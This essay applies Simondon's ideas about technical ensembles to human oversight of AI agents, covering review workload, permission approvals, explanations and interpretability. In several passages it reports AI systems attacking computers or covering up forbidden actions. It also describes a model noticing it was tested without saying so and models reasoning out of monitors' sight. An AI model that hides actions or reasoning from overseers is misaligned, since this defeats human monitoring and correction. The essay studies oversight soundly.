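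An agent that stops pursuing its assigned goal because of the damage is doing more than reducing the distance to that goal. But the agents did not adopt a lasting new goal, and Simondon could say that they fell back on another goal their makers had trained into them. The experiment doesn't refute him, though the newer model, unlike the older ones, mostly didn't behave as he would expect of a machine.

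The agents' request for a human also had little to do with ability. Three instructions of equal standing each named a different language, so someone with authority over the program had to choose. More skill would not have helped the agents find the right one.

A machine that passed the full test could replace the aims it was given, which is a reason not to leave it in charge of the railway. Human controllers can change their aims too, but employers have long experience of what people tend to want and of how to remove those who abuse their position. Proof that Simondon was wrong about machines would therefore strengthen the case for keeping people in control of the railway's aims.

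### Capability and definition

If Simondon's "permanent" describes what machines can do, there is strong evidence against his claim. AI agents already organize other agents on tasks where success is easy to check, and in one case they stopped needing a researcher's direction within three months. The claim is more plausible for work like the game, where the agents could not judge the result, but that limitation may apply only to the models of 2026.

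A trial could settle whether a particular control room still needs a human coordinator. The railway would put experienced controllers and an AI coordinator through the same simulated evenings. Some evenings would include facts that none of the systems represent, like the ferry, and the AI's designers would not know these facts in advance. Judges would compare the outcomes without knowing who had produced them. If the AI did at least as well as the controllers on the surprising evenings over a long series, that control room would no longer need a human coordinator in practice. If it did well only on evenings like those in its training, Simondon would have been right about that ensemble.

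If the claim is treated as a definition, no such test could refute it, but it risks being empty for the same reason. The remaining idea is that an ensemble needs something that can revise its goals, and in 1958 people were the only candidates.

Engineers could test that idea by comparing coordinators that are allowed to question their instructions with coordinators that aren't. If the second kind handled new conflicts just as well, the ability Simondon took as the mark of the living would not matter for coordination.

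Human beings don't always have that ability in practice either. In the note on individuation, Simondon writes that a community can turn its members into automata by giving them fixed functions and valuing stability above all. He calls the human being a rather dangerous automaton, always liable to invent new structures, but a controller whose employer punishes every departure from the timetable may never revise anything. Employing a human controller therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will do the work Simondon wanted the organizer to do.

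### The case for removing the human

Where a machine does better alone, keeping a person in charge harms people. If an AI coordinator would strand 50 passengers a year and a controller working with it would strand 80, the railway's staffing policy causes 30 more people to miss their last connection each year. This is a realistic worry because, in the meta-analysis of human–AI combinations, people tended to make the result worse where the AI alone was better. A person also costs money and adds delay, and the delay matters most when several systems are reacting to each other within seconds.

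The usual defence of the controller is that averages hide rare disasters. Arithmetic gives it some force. Suppose an AI coordinator has run for *n* days without a disaster. The highest daily risk *p* that is still compatible with this record, at the usual 95% level of confidence, satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

A thousand days without a disaster are still consistent with about one disaster a year. To show that disasters happen less than once in 30 years, the railway would need to run for about 90 years without one. A hundred similar railways could together accumulate those 90 years in about a year, but only if nobody changed the software during that time. So a company can learn that its AI does better on ordinary days long before it can learn whether the AI is safe on the worst day.

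This is a reason to have an independent safeguard, which doesn't have to be a person. Copies of one model tend to make the same choices, so a second copy may well miss what the first one missed. A model from another company might do better, as might a simple automatic device like the one that keeps two trains off the same track. A human controller is more independent than a copy if she doesn't learn about events only from the AI she is checking. She also has to keep her skills in practice. The argument would stop holding if enough experience eventually showed that the machines fail less often without her, which it could.

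### Who may set the ends

Legitimacy is a reason to keep a human coordinator even if machines improve. A decision is legitimate if the people it affects have reason to accept the decider's right to make it, even when they dislike the result. Holding back two trains for the ferry made some passengers late so that others could get home. A better forecast of the delays would not determine whose time mattered more. An AI coordinator might predict the consequences of each choice more accurately than anyone, but that doesn't give it the right to rank the passengers' interests.

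The claim that there should always be a human coordinator depends on this argument, because Simondon's own reason, that ignorance of machines causes alienation, mainly supports teaching people how machines work.

One objection is that nobody elected the controller. Her authority comes from the railway, which answers to regulators, courts and its passengers. The railway could give an AI coordinator the same authority on the same terms. People would still set the ends and could still change them or withdraw the authority, though they could do this from a boardroom. The norm requires human beings to remain the source of the ensemble's purposes, but it doesn't require one of them to sit among the machines as Simondon's conductor does.

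A purpose set by a board also has to cover decisions made in the control room. The rule "minimize total delay, but don't strand anyone overnight" would have settled the ferry case, but not a choice between delaying a full train of commuters and delaying a patient on the way to an operation. The AI would then have to rank people's interests without instructions, or ask somebody.

Whether people ought to set the ends is a moral question that measurement can't settle, but a railway can measure how often it comes up. It could publish its priorities, run the AI coordinator in a simulator, and count the conflicts that the priorities don't decide. It could also tell passengers and staff the facts and ask whether they would have accepted the AI's choice. If such conflicts came up several times a night and could not wait, the railway would need a person with authority on duty at all times, but if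 they came up twice a year, a manager could decide them by telephone.

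## Should people review single decisions or arrange the whole system?

A railway that keeps a person in charge of its automated systems still has to decide what she should do. She could approve or reject each system's proposals, one train at a time. Or she could leave those decisions to the systems and work on the rules that connect them, such as which system has priority when power runs short.

Much oversight policy, including Article 14 of the EU AI Act and many of the rules Green criticized, has a person review a system's output, while Simondon's coordinator works on the relations among machines. Systems engineers also work on these relations when they decide which program may write to a database, or what the other programs do when one fails. The choice between the two approaches has become urgent because AI agents now produce work much faster than people can check it.

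### How many agents one person can handle

Researchers who study the supervisory control of several robots estimate a person's capacity with a ratio they call fan-out. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give it as

*FO* = *N* / *I* + 1

*N* is the time a machine can run unattended before its performance drops too far, and *I* is the time a person needs to restore that performance. The formula adds 1 to count the machine the person is working on.

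If AI coding agents run for 20 minutes and then need 4 minutes of review, the formula gives 20/4 + 1 = 6 agents per person. The person reviews one agent's work while the other five run. Reviewing all six takes 24 minutes, and by then the first agent is ready for review again.

This schedule works only if the agents finish exactly in turn and she never pauses. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Six agents keep her busy all the time, and four keep her busy for 16 minutes in every 24, or 67%, so four is a more realistic number even when nothing goes wrong.

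Agents also have to wait for her. Cummings and Mitchell add the waiting time *W* to the denominator:

*FO* = *N* / (*I* + *W*) + 1

An agent may wait because she is busy with another one, or because she hasn't noticed that it has stopped. Switching between agents takes time too, which counts as part of *I*. With some invented but modest delays, the estimate falls by half:

| Delay, added to those above it | Calculation | Agents |
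|---|---|---|
| None | 20/4 + 1 | 6 |
| She takes 1 minute to recall what the agent was doing | 20/5 + 1 | 5 |
| The agent waits 2 minutes behind another | 20/7 + 1 | 3.9 |
| She takes 3 minutes to notice that it has stopped | 20/10 + 1 | 3 |

Cummings and Mitchell measured such delays in a simulation in which 12 people each supervised four drones. Including the delays lowered the estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how the software supported the operator. Most of the waiting occurred because operators had not noticed that a drone needed attention. Even when the software fired weapons automatically unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds, capacity fell by 36%. Only three people used each version of the software, so the percentages are rough.

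Averages also hide the moments when several agents need help at once. If each of six agents needs her for 4 minutes in every 24, at random times, the chance that at least two need her at a given moment is

1 − (5/6)⁶ − 6 · (1/6) · (5/6)⁵ ≈ 0.26

Failures often aren't random, either. If a shared server goes down, all six agents stop together, and the last one waits 20 minutes for her. A robotics paper, *Reverse to Advance* (2026), estimates that one operator helping ten robots would be busy 8.5% to 31% of the time, depending on the task, but warns that these averages don't limit how many alerts can arrive at once.

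Better agents can run for longer, which raises fan-out for robots that need the same short rescue after an hour as after 20 minutes, but not for agents whose work a reviewer has to read in full. An agent that runs for 60 minutes instead of 20 produces about three times as much to read, so review takes 12 minutes instead of 4 and fan-out is still six. If the agent instead does its old 20-minute job in 5 minutes, review still takes 4 minutes and fan-out falls to 5/4 + 1, or just over two. One person can then handle more agents only by reading less of what each one does.

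### What happens to review in practice

Reviewers at one software company read less, roughly speaking, according to the records of 802 developers studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer, and the company reached it ten months later. Total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

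The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Meanwhile, automated review grew from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

The code did not get visibly worse, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly. This could mean that the missing human reviews had been catching few faults, or that the automated reviewers caught the same ones. It could also be too early to tell, because He and colleagues note that their measures miss incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Reviewers may also have read code that they approved without comment.

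Coding agents also ask for permission before they run commands, and people review these requests even less carefully. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers swapped one request for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% blocked it. The figure was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and Anthropic was making the case for its checker, so developers at work may do better. But the decline over a session resembles the one Mackworth found in people watching his dial.

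Reviewing code carefully doesn't seem to make developers careful about the commands they approve. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Among the others, 67% did, and the difference was not statistically significant. More than two-thirds of all respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up.

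Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, but only 3% of its permission requests. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to around ten actions.

As people gain experience, they rely less on approving single steps. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with use, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users, according to the study reprinted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey stepped in more often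 because an agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a poor approach (54%) than because of a risky command (34%).

These figures show where people focus their attention, which may not be where it helps most. People who reject a plan may only be asking for a different one. Still, a company that relies on its developers to stop dangerous commands one by one is using the check they perform worst.

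### The case for arranging the whole

The alternative is to decide beforehand what the agents may do and how their work fits together. If an agent has no access to the customer database, nobody has to check its commands for one that would delete customer records. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, and more than half of the answers called for agents that have limits on what they can do and whose actions people can see or undo.

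A team can also decide in advance how agents hand work to each other. For example, it can require the agent that changes a checkout page to send a list of its changes to the agent that tests the page. The team can choose when the agents must stop and ask a person, too. Claude Code's automatic mode goes back to asking a person after the checker has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

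Somebody also has to control who may change these rules, because a limit protects very little if any hurried user can remove it. In June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a standing rule that let it run some commands without asking, and many of these rules allowed practically anything.

Arranging the whole system also means arranging the person's time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes two agents working for one person. One is building a sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day, while the other needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Each agent could search old records, work on something else or ask. An agent with other work to do may do better to ask early, because it can continue that work while the person answers.

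Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking that scores each agent's questions separately is optimal, because the best order depends on what else is waiting. In simulations with three or four tasks, considering the tasks in pairs cut costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules for when to ask. The agents' tasks were unrelated, but each agent could still delay the others because they shared one person.

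### Compatibility and workload

The fan-out estimate leaves out how machines affect each other, which is where Simondon starts. Crandall and Cummings (2007) assume that the robots perform independent tasks, and Cummings and Mitchell assume the same of drones. Suppose one coding agent renames a database field while another writes a report that reads the field under its old name. A reviewer could correctly approve each change on its own, and the report would still fail.

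The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of agents. *n* agents form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so six agents form 15 pairs and twelve form 66. Checking whether the agents' changes are compatible is a different job from checking whether each change is right, and it may not get done if everyone is busy reviewing individual changes.

But Simondon never asks how many machines one coordinator can keep compatible, how long she has to do it or who may overrule her. Nobody can keep 66 relations in mind, so developers reduce the number. *ParallelPilot* (2026) used interviews to identify five practices for supervising parallel coding agents, including isolating the agents from one another. An agent that works on its own copy of the code can't disturb the others until somebody merges the copies. It also can't respond to them, which makes the group more closed than Simondon would like.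 He doesn't consider limited human attention, which is a good reason to close machines to each other.

ParallelPilot is also the name of a tool built to support these practices. In a trial with 16 people, it helped them run more agents at once and finish more work, but did not improve their control over the agents. Some felt they knew the code less well, because the tool had taken over the tracking they used to do themselves.

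Developers who work with AI agents both arrange the system and review its work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one company. The developers set limits before an agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. Some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, which saved time but made them depend on whoever had written the tests.

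### What arrangement can't do for one person

Losing a flat because a bank wrongly refused a loan is harder to reverse than a software error, which a team can usually undo by restoring yesterday's version. The person refused needs somebody to look at her application, however low the bank's average error rate is.

Arranging the whole system can also hide who is answerable. One employee chose the cut-off score, another decided which records the software could read, and a third bought the system. Each can truthfully say they never saw her file. Gaube and colleagues found a small version of this problem when they applied their oversight framework to hiring. Writing down everyone's role revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave problems to the other.

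The bank could reduce the problem by making one person responsible for the arrangement and recording who changed which rule. Even among the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey, only 20% logged or audited what their agents did.

Mistakes in arranging the system also affect more people. A loan officer who misreads a file harms one applicant, while an engineer who sets the cut-off wrongly harms every applicant near it until somebody notices.

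None of this requires a person to look at every decision. Suppose the bank makes 10,000 decisions a month and has 100 hours of reviewers' time. If the reviewers look at every decision, they have 36 seconds for each. If 2% of applicants contest the result and the reviewers look only at those cases, they have half an hour for each. For loans this is clearly better, provided that contesting a decision is easy and the reviewer has the power to change it. But reviewing only contested decisions depends on people knowing that something may have gone wrong. An applicant knows the bank has refused her. A patient whose scan was wrongly cleared by a program has no reason to complain until she gets worse.

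### One hospital organized both ways

A hypothetical hospital takes 300 head scans a day. One program flags the 60 that may show bleeding. A second puts the scans in order for the radiologists, and a third reserves beds for patients who may need surgery. The radiologists have 14 hours a day between them, and a careful reading takes 4 minutes.

The hospital could have the radiologists read every scan, or only the flagged scans and a random 20 of the 240 unflagged ones. Suppose the program misses a bleed in one of every 500 scans it clears, or about one every two days, and that a careful reading always finds the bleed while a hurried one finds it half the time.

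| | Read every scan | Read flagged scans and a sample |
|---|---|---|
| Scans read each day | 300 | 80 |
| Time for each | 2.8 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Time left to work on how the programs fit together | None | 8 hours 40 minutes |
| Missed bleeds found | About one every 4 days | About one every 25 days |

Reading every scan is much better for the patients whose bleeds the program missed, even though the radiologists are rushed. The hospital would eventually learn from the sample how often its program fails, but eleven out of twelve of those patients would go home with their bleeds undetected.

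Then the supplier updates the detection program, and it flags twice as many scans. The ordering program moves all of them to the front of the queue, so a patient whose stroke comes from a clot waits longer for a reading. The bed program reserves a bed for each flagged patient, and the surgeons run out of beds. Radiologists reviewing one scan at a time would correct the false alarms, but the beds would fill up again the next morning. Someone with time to look at all three programs could make the bed program wait until a radiologist confirms the bleed.

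This hospital should pay for both careful reading and a coordinator. Reading all 300 scans carefully takes 20 hours a day, and the coordinator's time is extra. Radiologists spend 16 of those hours on the 240 unflagged scans and find one missed bleed for every 33 hours of that reading. If a later program missed only one bleed in 50,000 cleared scans, they would have to read for more than 3,300 hours to find one, and could probably help more patients by doing something else. Even then, someone would have to decide what the bed program should do with a flag.

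## What an overseer must understand about the machine

The person who decides what the hospital's bed program should do with a flag may know that the flag means a likely bleed, or that the last update doubled the number of flags. She may also know how the detection program turns a scan into a flag. Simondon is talking about this last kind of knowledge when he remarks that a person can command a machine and still remain outside it.

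### Commanding a machine from outside

In a passage that Crevoisier and Widmaier reprint, Simondon describes a worker who knows what enters a machine and what leaves it, but not what happens in between. The operation happens in front of him, but he does not take part in it, even if he gives the order to start. His order only triggers a sequence, through a control, that other people set up. Simondon calls this alienation and locates it in the break between knowing how a machine works and using it.

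By this test, an override button does not give an overseer any understanding of how the machine works. A radiologist who rejects a program's flag is pressing another button the designers provided, and she may know no more about the program than before.

Simondon proposed a technical culture as a remedy, and it would begin in childhood. He thought children should know what self-regulation and positive feedback are, just as they know mathematical theorems. A self-regulating device such as a thermostat counteracts a change, whereas positive feedback amplifies it, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and the sound grows into a howl. A child who understands this can recognize the same pattern in a video site that recommends whatever people watch, which leads more people to watch it.

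Some of what Simondon wanted people to learn is invisible. One of his examples is a radio relay on a mountain. To someone without technical education, it looks like a tower of modest height with a curved grille. To understand what it is for, a person has to know about the beam that travels through cloud and fog to a second tower on another mountain.

Simondon also wrote that objects made for ignorant users alienate people the most. The case for technical culture can mix the claim that ignorance of machines is bad for people with the claim that understanding machines makes someone a better overseer. Researchers can test the second claim, but no experiment on error rates could disprove the first, because ignorance may be bad for people even if the machines work perfectly.

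### What operators gain from knowing how a machine works

A mental model is a person's working idea of how a device behaves. David Kieras and Susan Bovair tested its value in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (1984), using a small control panel with switches and lights. Some people learned the operating steps by rote, while others first learned how the panel's imaginary components passed energy to one another. The second group learned the steps in about 28% less time. When taught inefficient steps, they used a shortcut 40% of the time, compared with 8% for the rote learners.

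A follow-up experiment showed that people needed the part of the explanation that told them which control acted on which component and what paths the energy could take. General principles added little.

Nancy Morris and William Rouse got a less encouraging result in 1985 with a simulated process plant. They gave some people guidelines for operating the plant, some the principles of how its variables affected each other, and some both. A written test confirmed that the groups knew different things. The guidelines helped people keep the plant steadier, but the principles made no difference to how much they produced or how well they diagnosed unfamiliar failures.

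The two experiments are compatible if knowing how a mechanism works helps only when a person can work out from it what to do next. On the panel, people who knew the path could use a light that was off to find the right switch, but in the plant, knowing how flow and level were related wasn't enough alone to identify a broken valve.

A good display can do part of this reasoning. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed an approach called ecological interface design, which shows operators the physical relations that a process has to obey as well as its separate readings. For a water tank, the relation is

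rate of change in volume = inflow − outflow

If 10 litres a minute enter a tank and 8 leave, the volume should rise by 2 litres a minute. If it stays constant, 2 litres a minute are leaking out. An operator could easily miss the leak because each of the three readings may look normal on its own dial, but a display that draws the expected level beside the actual one makes it obvious. The operator still has to understand why the two should match, which is roughly the kind of knowledge Simondon wanted schools to teach.

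### Literacy duties and rights to explanation

European law has a modest counterpart to technical culture. Article 4 of the AI Act deals with AI literacy, which the Act defines as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, the chapter containing this duty has applied since February 2025, long before the human oversight rules in Article 14 take effect.

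The original Article 4 told companies to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The July 2026 amendments weakened this duty. According to *EU AI Act* (2026), by the learning platform AI Campus, providers and deployers must still take measures to support AI literacy among employees and others acting for them, but they no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a particular level. A hospital could therefore meet the duty by offering its radiologists a general course on AI, even if they learned nothing about the program that flags their scans.

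Rights to explanation belong to the people a decision affects. The EU's data protection law entitles them to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied this to an Austrian woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she had to be able to understand which of her personal data had gone into the assessment and how, and that giving her a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that it might help to tell her how different data would have changed the result.

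American lenders must likewise give specific reasons for refusing credit. An applicant who learns that her short credit history counted against her can correct a mistake in it or apply again later. An overseer needs to know other things, such as whether the program generally penalizes short histories too heavily. Thousands of accurate explanations, each about one applicant, might not answer that question unless somebody compared them.

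### Explanation without the power to change anything

Explainable AI refers to methods that present the grounds for an AI system's output in a form people can follow. Some list the most important factors, some highlight parts of an image, and others show similar past cases. In *Openness and Closure*, Morato, Viana and Reigeluth (2025) ask whether such methods make a machine open in Simondon's sense.

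Morato and colleagues think explanations may begin to spread technical culture. They imagine a credit program that shows an applicant where its data came from, how it weighed them, and what a higher income would have changed. She could use this to question the decision, negotiate with the bank or join others in demanding different rules. But their idea of technical culture includes being able to modify a system or put it to a new use, and most explanation methods don't give users that power. They also warn that an oversimplified explanation can create a misleading sense of control. The remedy is partly circular, since people need some technical culture before they can use the explanations that are supposed to spread it.

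The point about power is right for overseers but too broad for everyone else. Simondon's ideal user owns and maintains a machine, so he is more like a farmer with a tractor than a bank's customer. A bank can't let applicants adjust the weights in its credit program, because each would have a reason to raise her own score. An applicant needs the power to correct her data and contest the result, while the overseer needs the power to suspend the program or change what other programs do with its output.

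The ideal is easier to apply to tools. Benabdallah and Peek (2024), in *Technical Mentality*, turn Simondon's ideas into four provisional principles for designing interactive systems:

- **Extension:** people can repair, modify and add to the system.
- **Integration:** the design takes account of the surroundings in which the system will work.
- **Legibility:** people can see and understand its operations.
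- **Expression:** the system encourages people to experiment with how it works.

Benabdallah and Peek's example is Imprimer, a system for controlling a computer-guided milling machine. Normally a person draws a shape, and software converts it into a long list of coordinates for the cutting tool. The list is hard to read, and the software makes many of the manufacturing decisions. They cite the historian David Noble's argument that this arrangement was designed to take control of production away from machinists. With Imprimer, the user writes the machine's instructions in a notebook that combines code, pictures and ordinary prose. She can send a command, watch the cut and adjust the next command, then share the notebook with others, who can adapt it.

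Benabdallah and Peek offer Imprimer as an illustration, so it isn't evidence that legibility makes people better at catching errors. A milling machine is also unusually easy to make legible, because each instruction corresponds to a movement the user can watch. Publishing the billions of numbers in a language model would let people inspect it without making it legible.

One philosopher of technology thinks explanation should complicate people's picture of automation rather than simplify it, and should draw in their anxieties about it. The philosopher borrows two terms from psychology to describe faults in philosophy itself. "Automation bias" stands for the habit of treating automation as one great force, and "complacency" for contentment with detailed case studies. The analogies are loose, because nobody can check a philosophy the way an experimenter who knows which gauge has failed can check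 an operator. But they fit a common weakness in debates about explanation, where people argue about "the black box" in general without asking what a particular person has to decide.

### Do explanations improve oversight?

The clearest medical test is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), in which 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure. Without help they were right 73% of the time. They then saw AI advice, some from a sound model and some from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw an explanation, which highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

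| Advice | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 |
| Sound model with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 |

The biased model's explanations highlighted parts of the image that had nothing to do with the disease, which should have revealed the bias. But the explanations recovered only about two of the eleven points lost, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

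Written explanations can make people's judgments worse. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, had 80 people judge whether factual claims were true. With an explanation from ChatGPT, people got about three-quarters right overall, compared with about 60% without help. When the explanation was wrong, they got only about a third right, while people without help got about half of the same claims right. These cases matter most for an overseer, whose job is to catch the machine's errors.

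Even a completely visible mechanism may not help an overseer catch mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some could see the model's whole formula, which multiplied features such as floor area by fixed amounts and added the results. When the formula was short, they were better at predicting the model's estimates. But people who could see the formula were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, such as the excessive price it gave a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The extra information probably distracted them from noticing that the apartment was unusual.

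Other experiments had better results. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reported five studies with 731 people, many of whom had to find the way out of a maze. An AI proposed an exit, and its explanation could show the route. In hard mazes, people who saw the route followed wrong advice less often, because they could see where it ran through a wall. In easy mazes, seeing the route made little difference. The general idea is that people check advice when checking takes much less effort than doing the task themselves.

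Much of the disagreement between the experiments comes from how easily a person can use the explanation to check the answer. Someone looking at a route through a maze can see where it goes wrong. A clinician can't spot an error from a highlighted patch of lung without already knowing what the patch should look like, and a fluent paragraph about a false claim gives the reader nothing to trace. Similarly, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made 308 people using answers from a language model rely more on both right and wrong answers, but that they relied less on the wrong ones when an explanation contradicted itself.

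When people see a machine's advice also affects how much they rely on it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested 199 people on choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide for themselves before they saw the AI's advice, and others had to wait for it or ask for it. These arrangements reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations alone did, though people liked them less. The hospital could use the first arrangement by having radiologists record their own reading before the flag appears.

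### When the developers cannot explain the model

Simondon's remedy assumes that somebody has the knowledge the user lacks. The inventor of an engine knows why each part is there and can teach others. The developers of a large AI model choose its design and training, but the training sets billions of numbers that no person selected. Working out what those numbers do is a research field called interpretability. So even the developers only partly understand what happens between a model's input and its output.

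For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to understand these mechanisms fully, by breaking a model into parts people could interpret and showing how those parts produce its behaviour. In December 2026 the team announced that it now prioritises research likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives several reasons, including a need to investigate incidents in which AI systems attacked real computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

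Another reason is that an overseer could read every line of reasoning a model writes as it works, which is the easiest way to oversee it, and still miss what decided the outcome. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

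Researchers are therefore trying to read the model's internal activity directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model to do this together. The first turns a list of the model's internal numbers, *h*, into a description in ordinary language. The second has to rebuild the list from the description alone, and produces its best attempt, *ĥ*:

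*h* → description → *ĥ*

Training rewards the pair for making *ĥ* close to *h*, so leaving important information out of the description lowers the reward. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers using the method found cases where the model had registered that it was being tested but had not said so. They backed up such findings with other methods.

They had good reason to, because the training rewards a description for being useful to the second copy, not directly for being true. Someone who reads these descriptions with no other evidence is in much the same position as the people who read ChatGPT's explanations of false claims. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that turn internal activity into text, but its team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

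Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire is more hopeful about understanding the mechanism itself. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers can now understand most neurons, the basic computing units, in models with up to trillions of parameters. Many researchers had concluded that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neurons. Cammarata attributes much of this apparent mixing in an early image model to flaws in its architecture and to weak tools. In a version with ordinary architectural improvements, at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

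He presents this as a working hypothesis. If it is right, investigators will find it much easier to trace a failure to its cause. They will still have to work out how millions of neurons act together on an input that nobody has tried, and an overseer with a few minutes per case can't do that.

### Knowing where the machine fails

An overseer can learn where a model tends to go wrong without knowing why. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), Cabrera, Perer and Hong gave people short statements of how well an AI performed on particular kinds of cases. They tested 225 participants across three tasks, including spotting fake reviews and identifying birds, and found that the statements could improve accuracy. People caught more of the AI's failures and relied on it more where it performed well.

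Seeing automation fail also seems to help. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process with an automatic aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though not thoroughly enough to remove the risk. This fits the review evidence that training doesn't prevent automation bias, but suggests that training can reduce the complacency behind some errors.

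A radiologist who checks scans one at a time therefore benefits more from knowing the program's typical failures than from a general account of neural networks. She needs to know which bleeds the program tends to miss, and to have a way to judge the scan independently.

The coordinator needs to know how the programs affect each other. Someone could understand every neuron in the detection program and still not know that each flag reserves a bed. Similarly, a person who studies only one tower in Simondon's relay will not find the beam between towers. AI literacy courses and explanations of single decisions are least likely to provide this kind of knowledge, because it concerns how one hospital has connected its programs.

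Knowledge of the mechanism matters most when a failure isn't on the list of past ones. If the operator of the Uber car in Tempe had known that its software couldn't classify someone away from a crossing as a pedestrian, she would have known where to expect trouble before any such crash had happened. She didn't need to understand the whole vision system. Kieras and Bovair's participants benefited from the same sort of specific, usable knowledge. Usually a developer or investigator who understands far more of the mechanism than the overseer has to find such facts, and somebody has to pass them on.

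Simondon asks for a broader education than this, and it may be worth having for other reasons. For oversight, the hospital could start by requiring its supplier to run each update on last month's scans before installing it. The radiologists would then learn which bleeds the new version missed, and the coordinator would see that it raised 120 flags a day instead of 60 before the bed program reserved any extra beds.
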